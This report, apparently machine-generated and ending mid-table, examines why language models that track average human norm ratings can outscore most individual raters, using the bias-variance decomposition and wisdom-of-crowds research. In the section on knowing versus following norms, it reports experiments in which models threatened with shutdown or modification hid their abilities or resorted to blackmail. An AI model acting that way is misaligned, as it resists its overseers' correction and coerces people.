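# Bias and variance in individual moral judgment measured against the population mean

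## What it means to outscore people at moral judgment

Researchers usually test the moral judgment of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by comparing it with people's. They ask a sample of people to rate how wrong, acceptable or appropriate the conduct is in a set of situations, and average the ratings for each situation. Then they give the model the same situations and measure how far its answers are from the averages. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the early systematic work on the morality of language models tested whether they could reproduce human judgments, and one system, Delphi, learned from 1.75 million such judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States.

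On some tests of moral judgment, newer models land closer to the average rating than most of the participants do, but this may not mean that they judge better than most people. Each person's rating contains some variation peculiar to that person, and averaging removes most of it, so anything that stays close enough to the average will outscore most individuals. Errors that people share remain in the average. How much of a high score this explains depends on quantities that need to be defined.

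### One item, three numbers

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used Americans' ratings of how appropriate 37 everyday behaviours are in each of 15 settings, a total of 555 scenarios. About forty people rated each scenario on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Reading in church received an average rating of 6.43, but GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, estimated the average at 2.73. The researchers think the model probably interpreted "reading" as a solitary and possibly disruptive activity during the service, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture.

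The third number comes from a hypothetical participant who answered 8. That answer would not be odd, because plenty of churchgoers would find reading entirely proper.

The participants and the model answered different questions. Participants gave their own view of each scenario, whereas GPT-4.5 was prompted to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a judgment of appropriateness already reports a shared norm more than a personal preference. They later gave the same prompt to three other models, and the answers on this item differed widely.

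| Judge | Answer | Distance from 6.43 | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.92 | 1.51 | 2.28 |
| Invented participant | 8 | 1.57 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5 | 8.05 | 1.62 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.73 | 3.70 | 13.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.35 | 4.08 | 16.65 |

An *item* is one scenario or statement that people and models judge. The *population mean*, μ, is the average rating an item would get if everyone in the chosen population rated it. The 6.43 for reading in church is a *reference mean*, the average over the people the researchers actually reached, and it estimates μ, which nobody has measured. The standard error of a reference mean is roughly how far it typically differs from μ, and its median across the 555 items was 0.32 points.

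A judge's *error* on an item is the gap between the judge's answer and the target. There are two common ways to turn many errors into one score. If a judge gives the answer xⱼ on item j, the target is tⱼ, and there are J items, then

MAE = (1/J) Σ |xⱼ − tⱼ|

MSE = (1/J) Σ (xⱼ − tⱼ)²

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) averages the distances between a judge's answers and the population means. The *mean squared error* (MSE) averages the squares of those distances, which gives large misses more weight. The choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. A judge who misses each of three items by 2 points has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. A second judge who hits two items exactly and misses the third by 5 points has an MAE of about 1.7 and an MSE of about 8.3, which is better than the first judge by MAE but much worse by MSE. Strimling and colleagues ranked models and people by MAE.

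The individual *variance*, σ², measures how much people disagree with one another. It is the average squared distance of their ratings from the population mean, and it doesn't depend on the model's ratings. If a population consisted of three people who rated an item 4, 6 and 8, the mean would be 6, the squared distances would be 4, 0 and 4, and the variance would be about 2.7. When the variance is high, people's ratings scatter widely around the mean, so many people would score badly on a test that used the mean as its answer key.

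### What counts as superhuman

In this line of research, "superhuman" means having a smaller error than most individual people, where error is the distance from the average of people's own answers. Over the full set of items, GPT-4.5 had a lower mean absolute error (MAE) than any of the 555 participants. It did badly on the item about reading in church, where anyone who answered 3 or higher came closer to the average.

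"Superhuman" has had several meanings. When Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess, its opponent was the best player available. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) complained in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that researchers applied the term to language benchmarks without settling whom the machine had to beat. For a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the human baseline was the majority vote of five annotators. For a test of word meanings, it was the average of the annotators' separate scores. For the first version of the reading test SQuAD, it was one arbitrary person's answer scored against the other people's answers, a method that Declerck and colleagues think likely understated human ability. A five-person vote is a very different baseline from a lone annotator, because the vote cancels some of the slips that a lone annotator makes.

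*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses a stricter definition, under which a model is superhuman if it matches the true label more often than the average annotator does. Since nobody can observe the true label directly, the paper derives bounds on both accuracies from the annotators' labels. The definition assumes that a true label exists, which seems safe enough for the colour of an object but is a substantial assumption for a moral question. The everyday-norms study avoids this assumption because it uses no *external standard*, meaning a correct answer defined without reference to average opinion.

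### Knowing a norm and following it

Such a score measures a model's knowledge of social norms, not its inclination to follow them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes this point in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, a blog post of 8 October. He praises the study but thinks one sentence in an earlier post by three of the study's authors conflated the two. Everyone sometimes breaks norms they know. Häggström points to experiments in which models threatened with modification or shutdown hid their abilities or resorted to blackmail, and he has little doubt that those models knew they were acting against social norms.

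He also quotes a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Candidates for the bureaucracy of imperial China had to write persuasive essays on Confucian ethics. The examination selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, which is a different skill from behaving well in office. The same doubt applies to a model's estimate of the average American's rating, perhaps more strongly, since the prompt openly asks what other people think.

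Tests can at least ask these questions separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a design that puts three of them to a model about the same dilemma: whether an action is morally acceptable, what a person would in fact do, and what the model itself would do ("Do you report?"). The design is meant to detect cases where the answers differ. Even the third question records only what the model says it would do, not what it does.

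### Whom the test favours

Häggström also writes that the models won although "the game is rigged in favor of humans", since the right answers are whatever humans would typically say. One reason to think so is that a model trained on text has to infer what people feel about reading in church, while a person can consult their own reaction. Another is that humans as a group cannot be wrong on this kind of test. If most Americans shared a prejudice about an item, it would shift the answer key, and a model without that prejudice would lose points.

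But this protects only the group, not its individual members. Our invented participant, who gave an 8, loses 1.57 points for being more relaxed than average about books in church, and a stricter participant who gave a 4 loses 2.43. Neither has made a mistake in any ordinary sense. Only someone whose every opinion matched the average would avoid such losses, and few people would match it across dozens of items. Scoring against the average therefore puts every individual at a disadvantage, which grows with the variance in ratings. A model that estimates the average has no such personal reactions to report, or at least is not prompted to report them.

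The same suspicion has come up in recent work outside morality. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) had 36 people and several models rate chatbot answers, and found that GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group's average more strongly than 29 of the 36 people's ratings correlated with the average of the others. It attributes this to models learning to reflect aggregate preferences, while individual judgments contain idiosyncratic variation. In the same data, GPT-5 tracked the group about as well as the average of two randomly chosen people did, which is a more modest description of the result than saying it beat about 80% of the participants.

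*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that an averaged quantity should be compared with another averaged quantity. When its five pooled models were compared with the mean of three human raters, and a human was compared with only one colleague, the models appeared closer to the human consensus than a human was on all three scoring criteria. When both were compared with the same two-person mean, the human was closer on the subjective criteria, even though the models had not changed.

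The opposite intuition may come easily partly because people underrate averages. In a series of experiments reported in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) found that many people expect the average of two estimates to be no more accurate than the typical estimate that went into it. In fact, the average is more accurate whenever the estimates fall on different sides of the truth. If an ox weighs 1,197 pounds, guesses of 1,150 and 1,250 miss by 50 pounds on average, but their mean, 1,200, misses by 3. If both guesses are too high, say 1,220 and 1,260, their mean misses by 43, exactly the average of the two misses. So the mean's absolute error is never larger than the average error of the guesses, and it is often much smaller.

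### Galton's ox

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards and discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, leaving 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported that the middle guess (the median) was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. He thought this creditable to democratic judgment.

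All of those figures were slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. Galton had reported the mean guess in a 1907 letter to *Nature*, *Ballot Box*, as 1,197 pounds, which matches the ox's weight to the nearest pound.

The mean of the guesses beat 786 of the entrants and tied with the other one, since the worksheets show a single winner with the exact weight. The median beat roughly nine entrants in ten. In Galton's table of percentiles, which Karl Pearson reprinted in *Statistical Investigations* (1924), the 40th percentile is 1,188 pounds and the 50th is 1,207, so only about a tenth of the guesses were as close to the published weight as the median was. The corrected figures hardly change that result. The individual guesses had a standard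 deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 62 pounds.

The reason the mean came out so well is less clear. F. H. Perry-Coste, a correspondent from Cornwall, objected that most people who enter such competitions are butchers and farmers, who judge animals' weight as part of their trade, so Galton had recorded a *vox expertorum*, a voice of experts. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were far too wild, but he admitted that he had no facts with which to test this. They were arguing about how much of the mean's accuracy came from the entrants' knowledge. Averaging can cancel the scatter of the guesses, but it cannot bring the mean close to 1,197 if the entrants on the whole think oxen are heavier than they are. Yaniv (2012) captures this by treating an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias.

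A biased crowd can still outdo its members. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of a member drawn at random. They applied this definition to an earlier experiment on sports betting whose participants were systematically biased. The crowd's predictions were not particularly accurate, but they were better than the individuals' in every condition. A judge can therefore be more accurate than most people and still be far from correct, provided that people share a bias and also vary around it.

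Rank also depends on the number of questions. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, put 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas to about 1,700 people. On a single question with a numerical answer, the crowd's median ranked, on average, at the 66th percentile of individual accuracy. Over a set of 20 such questions on one subject, it ranked at the 86th. Even good individuals sometimes made large errors, while the crowd was usually somewhat better than average, and a small, steady advantage over many questions produces a high rank. In the same way, GPT-4.5 could miss by 3.70 points on reading in church and still rank ahead of everybody.

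The guesses of Galton's crowd were checked against a weighing scale. In the everyday-norms study, the average is itself the answer key, so it scores perfectly by definition, and anything close to it shares part of that advantage. Staying close is still difficult, because a model has to estimate 555 different averages, which requires knowing, in effect, that Americans mind kissing at the movies more than reading in church. This leaves open how much of a high score comes from the arithmetic of averaging and how much from knowing what people think.

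## How one person's error splits into parts

The invented participant who gave reading in church an 8 was 1.57 points above the average of 6.43. She may find most behaviour more acceptable than other people do. She may judge most behaviour as others do but like books. Or she may have answered in a cheerful mood and would have said 7 the next morning. Averaging over many people removes all three effects, but they show up differently in the data, so it helps to give each its own term.

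### Level, pattern and occasion

If person i rates item j on occasion t, the rating is

xᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + Lᵢ + Pᵢⱼ + Oᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's population mean. The person's *level*, Lᵢ, is how far their ratings lie above or below other people's across all items. The *pattern*, Pᵢⱼ, is the person's lasting disagreement with others about this particular item, after allowing for level. The *occasion* part, Oᵢⱼₜ, is the part of the rating that would have been different at another time. If the population mean is 6.43, the rating of 8 could be 6.43 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.27.

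This split assumes almost nothing about how people judge, because each term is defined as what remains after subtracting the terms before it. Levels therefore average to zero across the population, patterns average to zero across people on every item and across items for every person, and the occasion parts average to zero over all the times a person might have answered.

The vocabulary comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about professionals who disagree when they ought to agree. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies it to doctors who outline tumours before radiation treatment. If one doctor consistently draws larger outlines than another, they differ in level. If they differ only over certain kinds of tumour, theVariation is called pattern, and variation caused by tiredness or a tight schedule is called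 occasion. The book counts occasion as part of pattern, but in this report pattern means only the stable remainder, so that the three parts add up without overlapping. The general idea is older. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes generalizability theory, a method from educational and job testing that estimates several sources of error at once, including people's inconsistency from one occasion to the next.

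Suppose that three people make up an entire population and rate three behaviours from 0 to 9.

| | Shouting in a library | Eating on a bus | Laughing at a party | Own average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 | +1 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | −1 |
| Population mean | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | |

Ana is a point more tolerant than average, so from her level alone we would expect her to rate shouting in a library 3. She rated it 4, so her pattern on that item is +1. Her pattern is −1 on the bus and 0 at the party. The patterns sum to zero in every row and every column, a property that Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes from *Noise*. Pattern still adds to error because the squared patterns do not cancel.

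If each person rates each item only once, we can't separate pattern from occasion. Ana's extra point for shouting may be a settled view or a passing one, and we have to ask her again to find out. If her occasion parts are independent, the average squared difference between two of her answers to the same item is twice the occasion variance. The second round should be on another day, because a good mood that lasts a whole session raises every rating in it and can't be distinguished from a high level.

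Differences between items are not part of anyone's error. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement among people who label test questions for AI systems in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. Their first formula for pattern noise took the standard deviation of the items' average labels. If everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, this formula gives about 0.49, although nobody disagrees. They noticed this and proposed taking the standard deviation of the labels on each item, then the standard deviation of those figures. As written, that formula also fails, because it gives zero whenever people disagree equally on every item, however much they disagree. Subtracting μⱼ first, as the rating model does, avoids both problems.

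### Distance from the population mean

When the population mean is the answer key, a person's error on an item is L + P + O, and its square is

(L + P + O)² = L² + P² + O² + 2LP + 2LO + 2PO

The three products at the end average to zero. For any one person, L is the same number on every item while P averages zero across items, so the LP products cancel. O averages zero for each combination of person and item, and this cancels the two products that contain it. Only the squares are left:

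average person's MSE against μ = level variance + pattern variance + occasion variance = σ²

In the table, the nine squared distances from the population means add up to 12, so the average is 1.33. The level variance is 0.67 and the pattern variance is 0.67. (Occasion contributes nothing if the three would give the same answers again.)

The formula has no term for a mistake that everybody makes, because a shared mistake shifts the population mean μ and everyone's judgments equally, so nobody's distance from μ changes. The average person's score therefore measures only how much people differ from each other and how much each person's judgments vary from day to day.

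The identity requires squared errors, because absolute errors don't split into parts that sum to the whole. In the table, the mean absolute distance is 0.89, while the levels and patterns have mean absolute sizes of 0.67 each, which add up to 1.33. Applying the identity to the MAE scores of the everyday-norms study therefore needs a further assumption about how the ratings are distributed.

### Distance from an external standard

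Now suppose that the item has an external standard, T. The shared bias is B = μ − T, and a person's error is their distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

x − T = (x − μ) + B

Squaring gives (x − μ)² + B² + 2B(x − μ). B is the same for everyone and x − μ averages zero, so the last term disappears:

average person's MSE against T = B² + σ²

In this example, the whole population is four people, who rate an item 6, 8, 9 and 9, and the correct answer is 5.

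| Rating | Squared distance from the mean (8) | Squared distance from the standard (5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 16 |
| Average | 1.5 | 10.5 |

The shared bias is 3. Its square, 9, plus the variance of 1.5 gives the mean squared error of 10.5. Of the four people, the one who answered 6 is furthest from the mean but closest to the standard. The person who answered 8 matches the mean but is 3 points from the standard.

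Over many items, B² is the average of the squared biases. A population that is 2 points too lenient on one item and 2 points too harsh on another has no bias on average, but each item still adds 4 to the squared error, so the squaring must come before the averaging. Galton's ox was a favorable case, with B close to zero, so nearly all of the average entrant's squared error (about 62², or 3,800) was variance.

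In the error equation from *Noise*, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the variability of the errors. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate it in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but off to one side, so anyone could guess where its next shot would go. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Evan Nesterak that the equation was "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it gives noise the same weight as the biases he had spent his career studying.

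The more important restriction for moral ratings is the statement in *Noise*, quoted by Hai-Jew, that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since error presupposes a true value. This is a fair objection to using B² + σ² on a question such as whether one may read in church, and the formula is best read as describing what would follow if there were a true value T. The identity against the population mean μ doesn't require a true value, because μ exists wherever a population has opinions. *Noise* also defines noise as unwanted variability, so the term implies that the disagreement it measures is undesirable, whereas "variance" leaves open whether people who disagree about reading in church are making errors.

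### Averaging several people

Draw k people at random from the population and call their distances from the mean d₁, d₂, and so on up to dₖ. The average of their ratings misses μ by (d₁ + … + dₖ)/k. Squaring this produces k squares and k(k − 1) cross-products, all divided by k². Each square is σ² on average. A cross-product such as d₁d₂ averages zero if the draws are independent, because one person's high rating is then no clue to the next person's. What remains is kσ²/k², or σ²/k. Every rater carries the shared bias in full, so it survives the averaging untouched:

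expected squared error of the average of k people, against T = B² + σ²/k

With the numbers from the example, and a large population in which a quarter of people answer 6, a quarter 8 and half 9, this gives:

| People averaged | Expected squared distance from the mean (8) | Expected squared distance from the standard (5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 9.75 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 9.15 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 9.015 |
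| Everyone | 0 | 9 |

Averaging ten people's judgments instead of using one person's removes 90% of the squared error measured against the population mean (the middle column), but only 13% by the other measure, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias people share. A reader who saw only the middle column would overestimate how much averaging helps on this item. A reference mean is also an average, so with forty independent raters it keeps one fortieth of the individual variance and all of the shared bias.

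Averaging different people's judgments reduces level, pattern and occasion variance, but averaging one person's repeated judgments reduces only occasion variance, because that person's level and pattern stay the same. *Noise* describes a study in which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had people guess the same quantity twice. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either, but the gain was only about a tenth of what a second person's opinion would bring, according to a passage that Hai-Jew quotes. The gain was larger when people waited before guessing again. This fits the model, since a person who still remembers their first answer is not really producing a new one.

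### What people have in common

Raters are rarely independent in the strict sense. Let C be the average product of two raters' distances from the mean, their covariance. The cross-products then no longer vanish, and the expected squared error of k people's average becomes

B² + σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × C

Scott Page, a complex systems researcher at the University of Michigan, gives this formula in slides from 2011. As k grows, the middle term shrinks toward zero, while the last term approaches C. If σ² is 1.5 and C is 0.3, the average of ten raters has an expected squared distance from μ of 0.15 + 0.27 = 0.42. That is about the same as for three or four independent raters, and adding more raters can't bring it below 0.3.

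A positive C can come from the way researchers recruit. If all forty people who rated reading in church were regular churchgoers, they would probably lean the same way relative to Americans in general. Adding forty more churchgoers would not cancel this out, so their shared lean would bias the sample. If every American had the same lean, it would shift μ itself and count towards B, because variance covers only differences between people.

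Whether an influence counts as bias or variance therefore depends on the population. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) gives an example in which people guess the number of candies in a jar. If someone mentions the figure 400 to one group and 800 to another, the two groups' average guesses are very different. Within each group, the hint produces a shared bias. When the groups are pooled, part of the effect becomes variance, because the hints pulled people in different directions. More generally, Wahid and colleagues point out that a psychological bias adds to statistical bias when most people have it and to noise when it takes different forms in different people. By the same reasoning, a moral attitude that is nearly universal in one country and rare elsewhere would add little to the variance within that country but much more to the variance of a worldwide sample.

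Conversation also makes raters' judgments depend on one another. Cancer specialists meet in tumour boards to discuss difficult cases, and Wahid and colleagues worry that simultaneous discussion can spread one member's error to the rest. They suggest that members write down their recommendations before the discussion.

People's judgments can spread across the whole scale and still share a bias in the same direction, so wide disagreement doesn't prove that their errors are independent. Douven (2026) distinguishes disagreement from independence in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a study of 15 language models that estimated the probability of real events. One of his methods used past questions to learn how much weight to give each model. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors had little in common with the others' errors (a rank correlation of 0.48), and had almost no relation to each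 model's individual accuracy (−0.08).

Plain averaging did badly in the same study. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the simple average of the models had a mean squared error of 0.313. Answering "50%" to every question would have had a lower error, 0.25. Averaging cancelled the models' disagreements but left the errors they shared.

### Where the identity comes from

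Researchers have found the relation between B², σ² and the average individual error useful enough to name it several times. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for committees of neural networks whose outputs they averaged. They wrote it as

committee's squared error = average squared error of the networks − ambiguity

where the ambiguity is the variance of the networks' outputs around the committee's output. Put the population mean in place of the committee's output and T in place of the correct value, and this becomes B² = (B² + σ²) − σ². Their version also lets some members count for more than others, provided that the weights are positive and sum to one.

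Krogh and Vedelsby were interested in ambiguity because it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The committee's squared error cannot be negative, so the networks' average squared error is always at least as large as the ambiguity. If the networks disagree widely on an input, their average error on it must therefore be large. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. At each step they searched 800 random inputs for the one on which five networks disagreed most, and supplied its correct answer. The committee learned a simple test function better this way than from randomly chosen examples. But they also noted that low ambiguity does not imply low error, because networks can agree on a wrong answer. Similarly, a survey of moral opinion can estimate σ² as precisely as its budget allows, but a small σ² places no limit on B.

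This decomposition has the same algebra as the *bias-variance trade-off* in machine learning textbooks, but its averages run over people instead of possible training sets. In the textbook version, one imagines training a single method repeatedly on fresh samples of data. Variance is how much the trained model's prediction moves from sample to sample, and bias is how far the average prediction lies from the truth. A flexible method follows every sample closely, which tends to lower the bias and raise the variance, and a rigid method does the reverse. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that their own averages also differ from the textbook ones, because they run over the members of a committee. Nobody sets how flexible a population is, and there is no general reason why people's shared bias should fall as their disagreement rises. σ² also doesn't measure how a language model's answers would have differed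 if its developer had trained it on different text.

The identity is best known as the *diversity prediction theorem*, a name from Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*. In his version, the crowd's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the predictions. His example is the 2005 draft, in which American football teams take turns choosing new players. Seven analysts had predicted the positions of the first dozen picks. Their total squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. The diversity of their predictions was 102.9, so the crowd's error was 34.4, smaller than any single analyst's. Page concluded that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability" and called this a mathematical fact.

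The equation is certainly a fact, but I think the usual lesson from it is wrong, and so do several critics.

Reia and Fontanari object that diversity and average individual error cannot vary independently, and Romaniega (2023) describes a basic mathematical error in arguments for diversity that start from the theorem. If the four ratings above are spread out from 6, 8, 9 and 9 to 4, 8, 10 and 10, the mean stays at 8 and the variance quadruples from 1.5 to 6, but the average individual error against the standard of 5 rises from 10.5 to 15. The crowd's squared error therefore stays at 9. Extra spread reduces the crowd's error only if it moves the mean towards the truth. In the forecasts of American economic output that Reia and Fontanari examined, greater spread went with larger crowd errors.

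The theorem guarantees that the mean's squared error is no larger than the average individual squared error, but it doesn't determine how many individuals the mean beats. A few people with very large errors can raise that average enough that the mean does worse than most individuals. If four people answer 5, 5, 5 and 9 and the truth is 5, the average individual squared error is 4 and the mean's is 1, even though three of the four people were exactly right. Reia and Fontanari report one forecast in which the crowd did worse than about 85% of its members. Across nearly 10,000 forecasts of several economic indicators, the crowd beat most of its members less than 70% of the time and all of them less than 2% of the time.

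## When following the average beats most people

A model does not have to match the population mean to outscore the average person. Call the distance between its answer to item j and μⱼ its *tracking error*, dⱼ. The model's MSE is the average of dⱼ² over the items and the average person's MSE is σ², so the model beats the average person if

average of dⱼ² < σ²

In the everyday-norms study, the median standard error of 0.32 points implies an individual variance σ² of about 40 × 0.32² = 4.1 for a typical scenario. If σ² were 4.1 for every scenario, a model could miss every population mean by 2 points on the ten-point scale and still narrowly beat the average participant.

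The condition holds for any distribution of people's ratings. Davis-Stober and colleagues use a similar inequality to compare a crowd with one of its members, and they chose squared error partly because it doesn't require assuming that judgments are normally or even symmetrically distributed.

A model's tracking error can come from being too strict about everything, misjudging particular items, and giving different answers from one run to the next. Strimling and colleagues gave each model each scenario five times and averaged the answers, which removes about four fifths of the variance between runs. Participants rated each of their scenarios only once, so the comparison favours the models, though not by much if their answers barely vary between runs.

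### Steady answers can still lose

A judge can be free of individual variation and still do badly. The simplest such judge gives every behaviour the same rating. Ana, Ben and Carl, the three-person population from the earlier table, rated behaviours whose means were 2, 5 and 8. A judge who always answers 5 misses these means by 3, 0 and 3, for an MSE of 6. Ana and Carl each have an MSE of 1.67 and Ben has 0.67, so the constant judge does worse than all three.

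The best constant is the average of the item means, and its MSE is the variance of those means. It therefore beats the average person only when people's judgments of the same item vary more than the item means do.

On a test that mixes plainly good and plainly bad conduct, the constant should do worse than a typical person. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, participants rated 20 scenarios chosen as immoral and 20 chosen as moral on a scale from −3 to +3, and the averages were −2.00 and 1.90. The best constant is close to zero, about 1.95 points from either average, so its MSE is at least 3.8. The study's test statistic implies a variance of about 1.8 within each group of scenarios, assuming it compared two equal groups of 200 ratings. Some of that variance comes from differences between scenarios, so σ² is probably lower.

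The result is less clear for everyday norms. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) collected the ratings for *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, where the averages for the 37 behaviours range from 0.71 for fighting to 7.70 for drinking water. The variance of these averages is about 2.5, less than 4.1. Differences between situations add to this, since the same behaviour may suit a bar and not a job interview. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard in which behaviours and situations accounted for more of the variance in ratings than raters did. If that is still true, a constant answer loses here too.

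A judge who gives every item the same answer would easily beat the average person on a test made up only of hard dilemmas. Suppose that every item has a mean between 4 and 5 and that σ² is 6. A judge who always answers 4.5, without reading the questions, has an MSE of at most 0.25, while the average person's MSE is 6, at least 24 times as large. I would therefore want to see the constant judge's score beside the model's on any test of this kind.

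A judge between these extremes can also do well. One who rated the three behaviours 3, 5 and 7 would understate the differences between them by a third, but would have an MSE of 0.67, tying with Ben and beating Ana and Carl.

### The average person and most people

Suppose that 90% of people rate an item 9 and 10% rate it 0. The population mean is 8.1. Most people miss it by 0.9 and the rest miss it by 8.1, so the average squared error is

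0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 65.61 = 7.29

A model that answers 7.1 has a squared error of 1, which is far below the average across people but still higher than the squared error of 90% of them. Using absolute error doesn't remove this discrepancy, because the model's error is 1 and the average across people is 1.62. If the model answers 7.3 instead, its absolute error falls to 0.8 and it beats everyone.

A model can also beat most people even when its squared error is larger than people's average squared error, σ². Suppose 30% of people answer 0, 30% answer 9 and 40% answer 4.5. The mean is 4.5 and σ² is 12.15. A model that misses the mean by 4 points has a squared error of 16, which is worse than σ², but it is still closer to the mean than the 60% of people who answered 0 or 9.

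In the economic forecast where 85% of the forecasters beat their own crowd, four of the 39 had given wildly wrong estimates. Reia and Fontanari also replaced the real forecasters with simulated ones whose guesses had the same variance but were normally distributed around the true value. The simulated crowds beat most of their members in 99.8% of forecasts, compared with about two thirds for the real crowds.

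When the population mean is the answer key, ratings are centred on the target by construction, as estimates are in the simulation but not in real forecasting. Unlike the simulation's estimates, though, moral ratings need not be normally distributed. On a bounded scale they often pile up at one end, as in the example with the 9s and 0s.

### More items, higher percentile

A small, steady advantage leads to a higher rank on a longer test, because the luck that puts some people close to the mean on a single item averages out over many items.

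To put numbers on this, assume that people's distances from the mean are normally distributed with the same variance σ² for every person and item, and that a person's distance on one item tells us nothing about their distance on the next. Dividing each distance by σ gives a standard normal variable. The sum of the squares of J such variables has, by definition, a chi-square distribution with J degrees of freedom. Call this sum X. A person's MSE over J items is then σ²X/J. If a model's MSE is c times σ², the model beats everyone for whom X/J is greater than c:

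share of people beaten = P(X > cJ)

The ratio X/J averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √(2/J). With 5 items, the standard deviation is 0.63, so people's scores vary widely and a 10% advantage means little. With 50 items it is 0.20, and the same advantage is half a standard deviation. With 500 items it is 0.063, and the advantage is more than one and a half standard deviations.

| Model's MSE | 1 item | 5 items | 50 items | 500 items |
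|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the average person's | 32% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| 10% lower | 34% | 48% | 67% | 95% |
| 37% lower | 43% | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A reader can check the larger entries by hand using the Wilson–Hilferty transformation. As Cook (2025) states in *Chi squared approximations*, the cube root of X/J is approximately normal with mean 1 − 2/(9J) and variance 2/(9J). For 50 items the mean is 0.9956 and the standard deviation is 0.0667. The cube root of 0.9 is 0.9655, which lies 0.45 standard deviations below the mean, and 67.4% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The same steps give 94.7% for 500 items, and 98.1% for an MSE 37% lower on 50 items.

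The first row stays below 50% because the chi-square distribution is skewed. A minority of people with large errors raise the average error above the median, so a model whose error equals the average does worse than slightly more than half of people.

Across the second row, the model's advantage stays at 10%, but its rank rises from below the middle to the 95th percentile because the test gets longer. We therefore can't infer how much better a model is from its percentile unless we also know how many items people rated. In the everyday-norms study, where the models outscored at least 96% of participants, each participant rated 50 scenarios. Under the same assumptions, a model with an MAE 10% below the average person's would beat a little over 80% of people on 50 items.

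### What holds the percentile down

The table's assumptions favor the model, at least if it has a small edge. One assumption is that every item has the same variance. In the everyday-norms study, the standard errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.53, which with forty raters corresponds to variances from under 0.1 to about 11. Items on which everybody agrees add almost nothing to the differences between people's scores, so if half of a 50-item test consisted of such items, scores would vary about as much as on a 25-item test.

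It matters that some people are more typical than others. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that assumes this. The method scores each respondent's "cultural competence" by how well their answers agree with the group's, then estimates the consensus as an average weighted toward higher scorers. Someone with a low score may know the consensus perfectly well and disagree with it, although the word "competence" suggests they know less about it.

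Suppose half the population is typical, with a variance of 0.5σ², and half is unusual, with a variance of 1.5σ². The average MSE across people is still σ². On a long test, a model with an MSE of 0.9σ² beats the unusual half but not the typical half, which puts it at the 50th percentile. Adding more items can't raise its percentile, because the typical people really are closer to the population mean than the model is.

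Deviations that persist from item to item have a similar effect. A harsh person is harsh on item after item, so their deviations even out less over fifty ratings than independent deviations would. *The effect of faith in intuition on moral judgment* gives an idea of how strong this consistency is. Participants rated the wrongness of 12 clearly harmful acts, such as murder, and 12 ambiguous ones, such as eating one's own dog after a car had killed it. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people who score high on some items score high on the others, was 0.926 for the ambiguous acts and 0.912 for the clear ones. With 12 items, these figures imply an average correlation of about 0.5 between items within each set. Harshness carried over less between the two sets, which had a correlation of 0.38.

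If the correlation is 0.5 throughout, half of σ² is level variance. A person's MSE on a very long test approaches L² + 0.5σ², where L is their level. People's scores therefore vary at least as much as they would on a test of about four independent items, however many items the test has. The table below shows how this correlation and the mixture of typical and unusual people affect a model's rank on 50 items.

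| Population | Model's MSE 10% lower | Model's MSE 37% lower |
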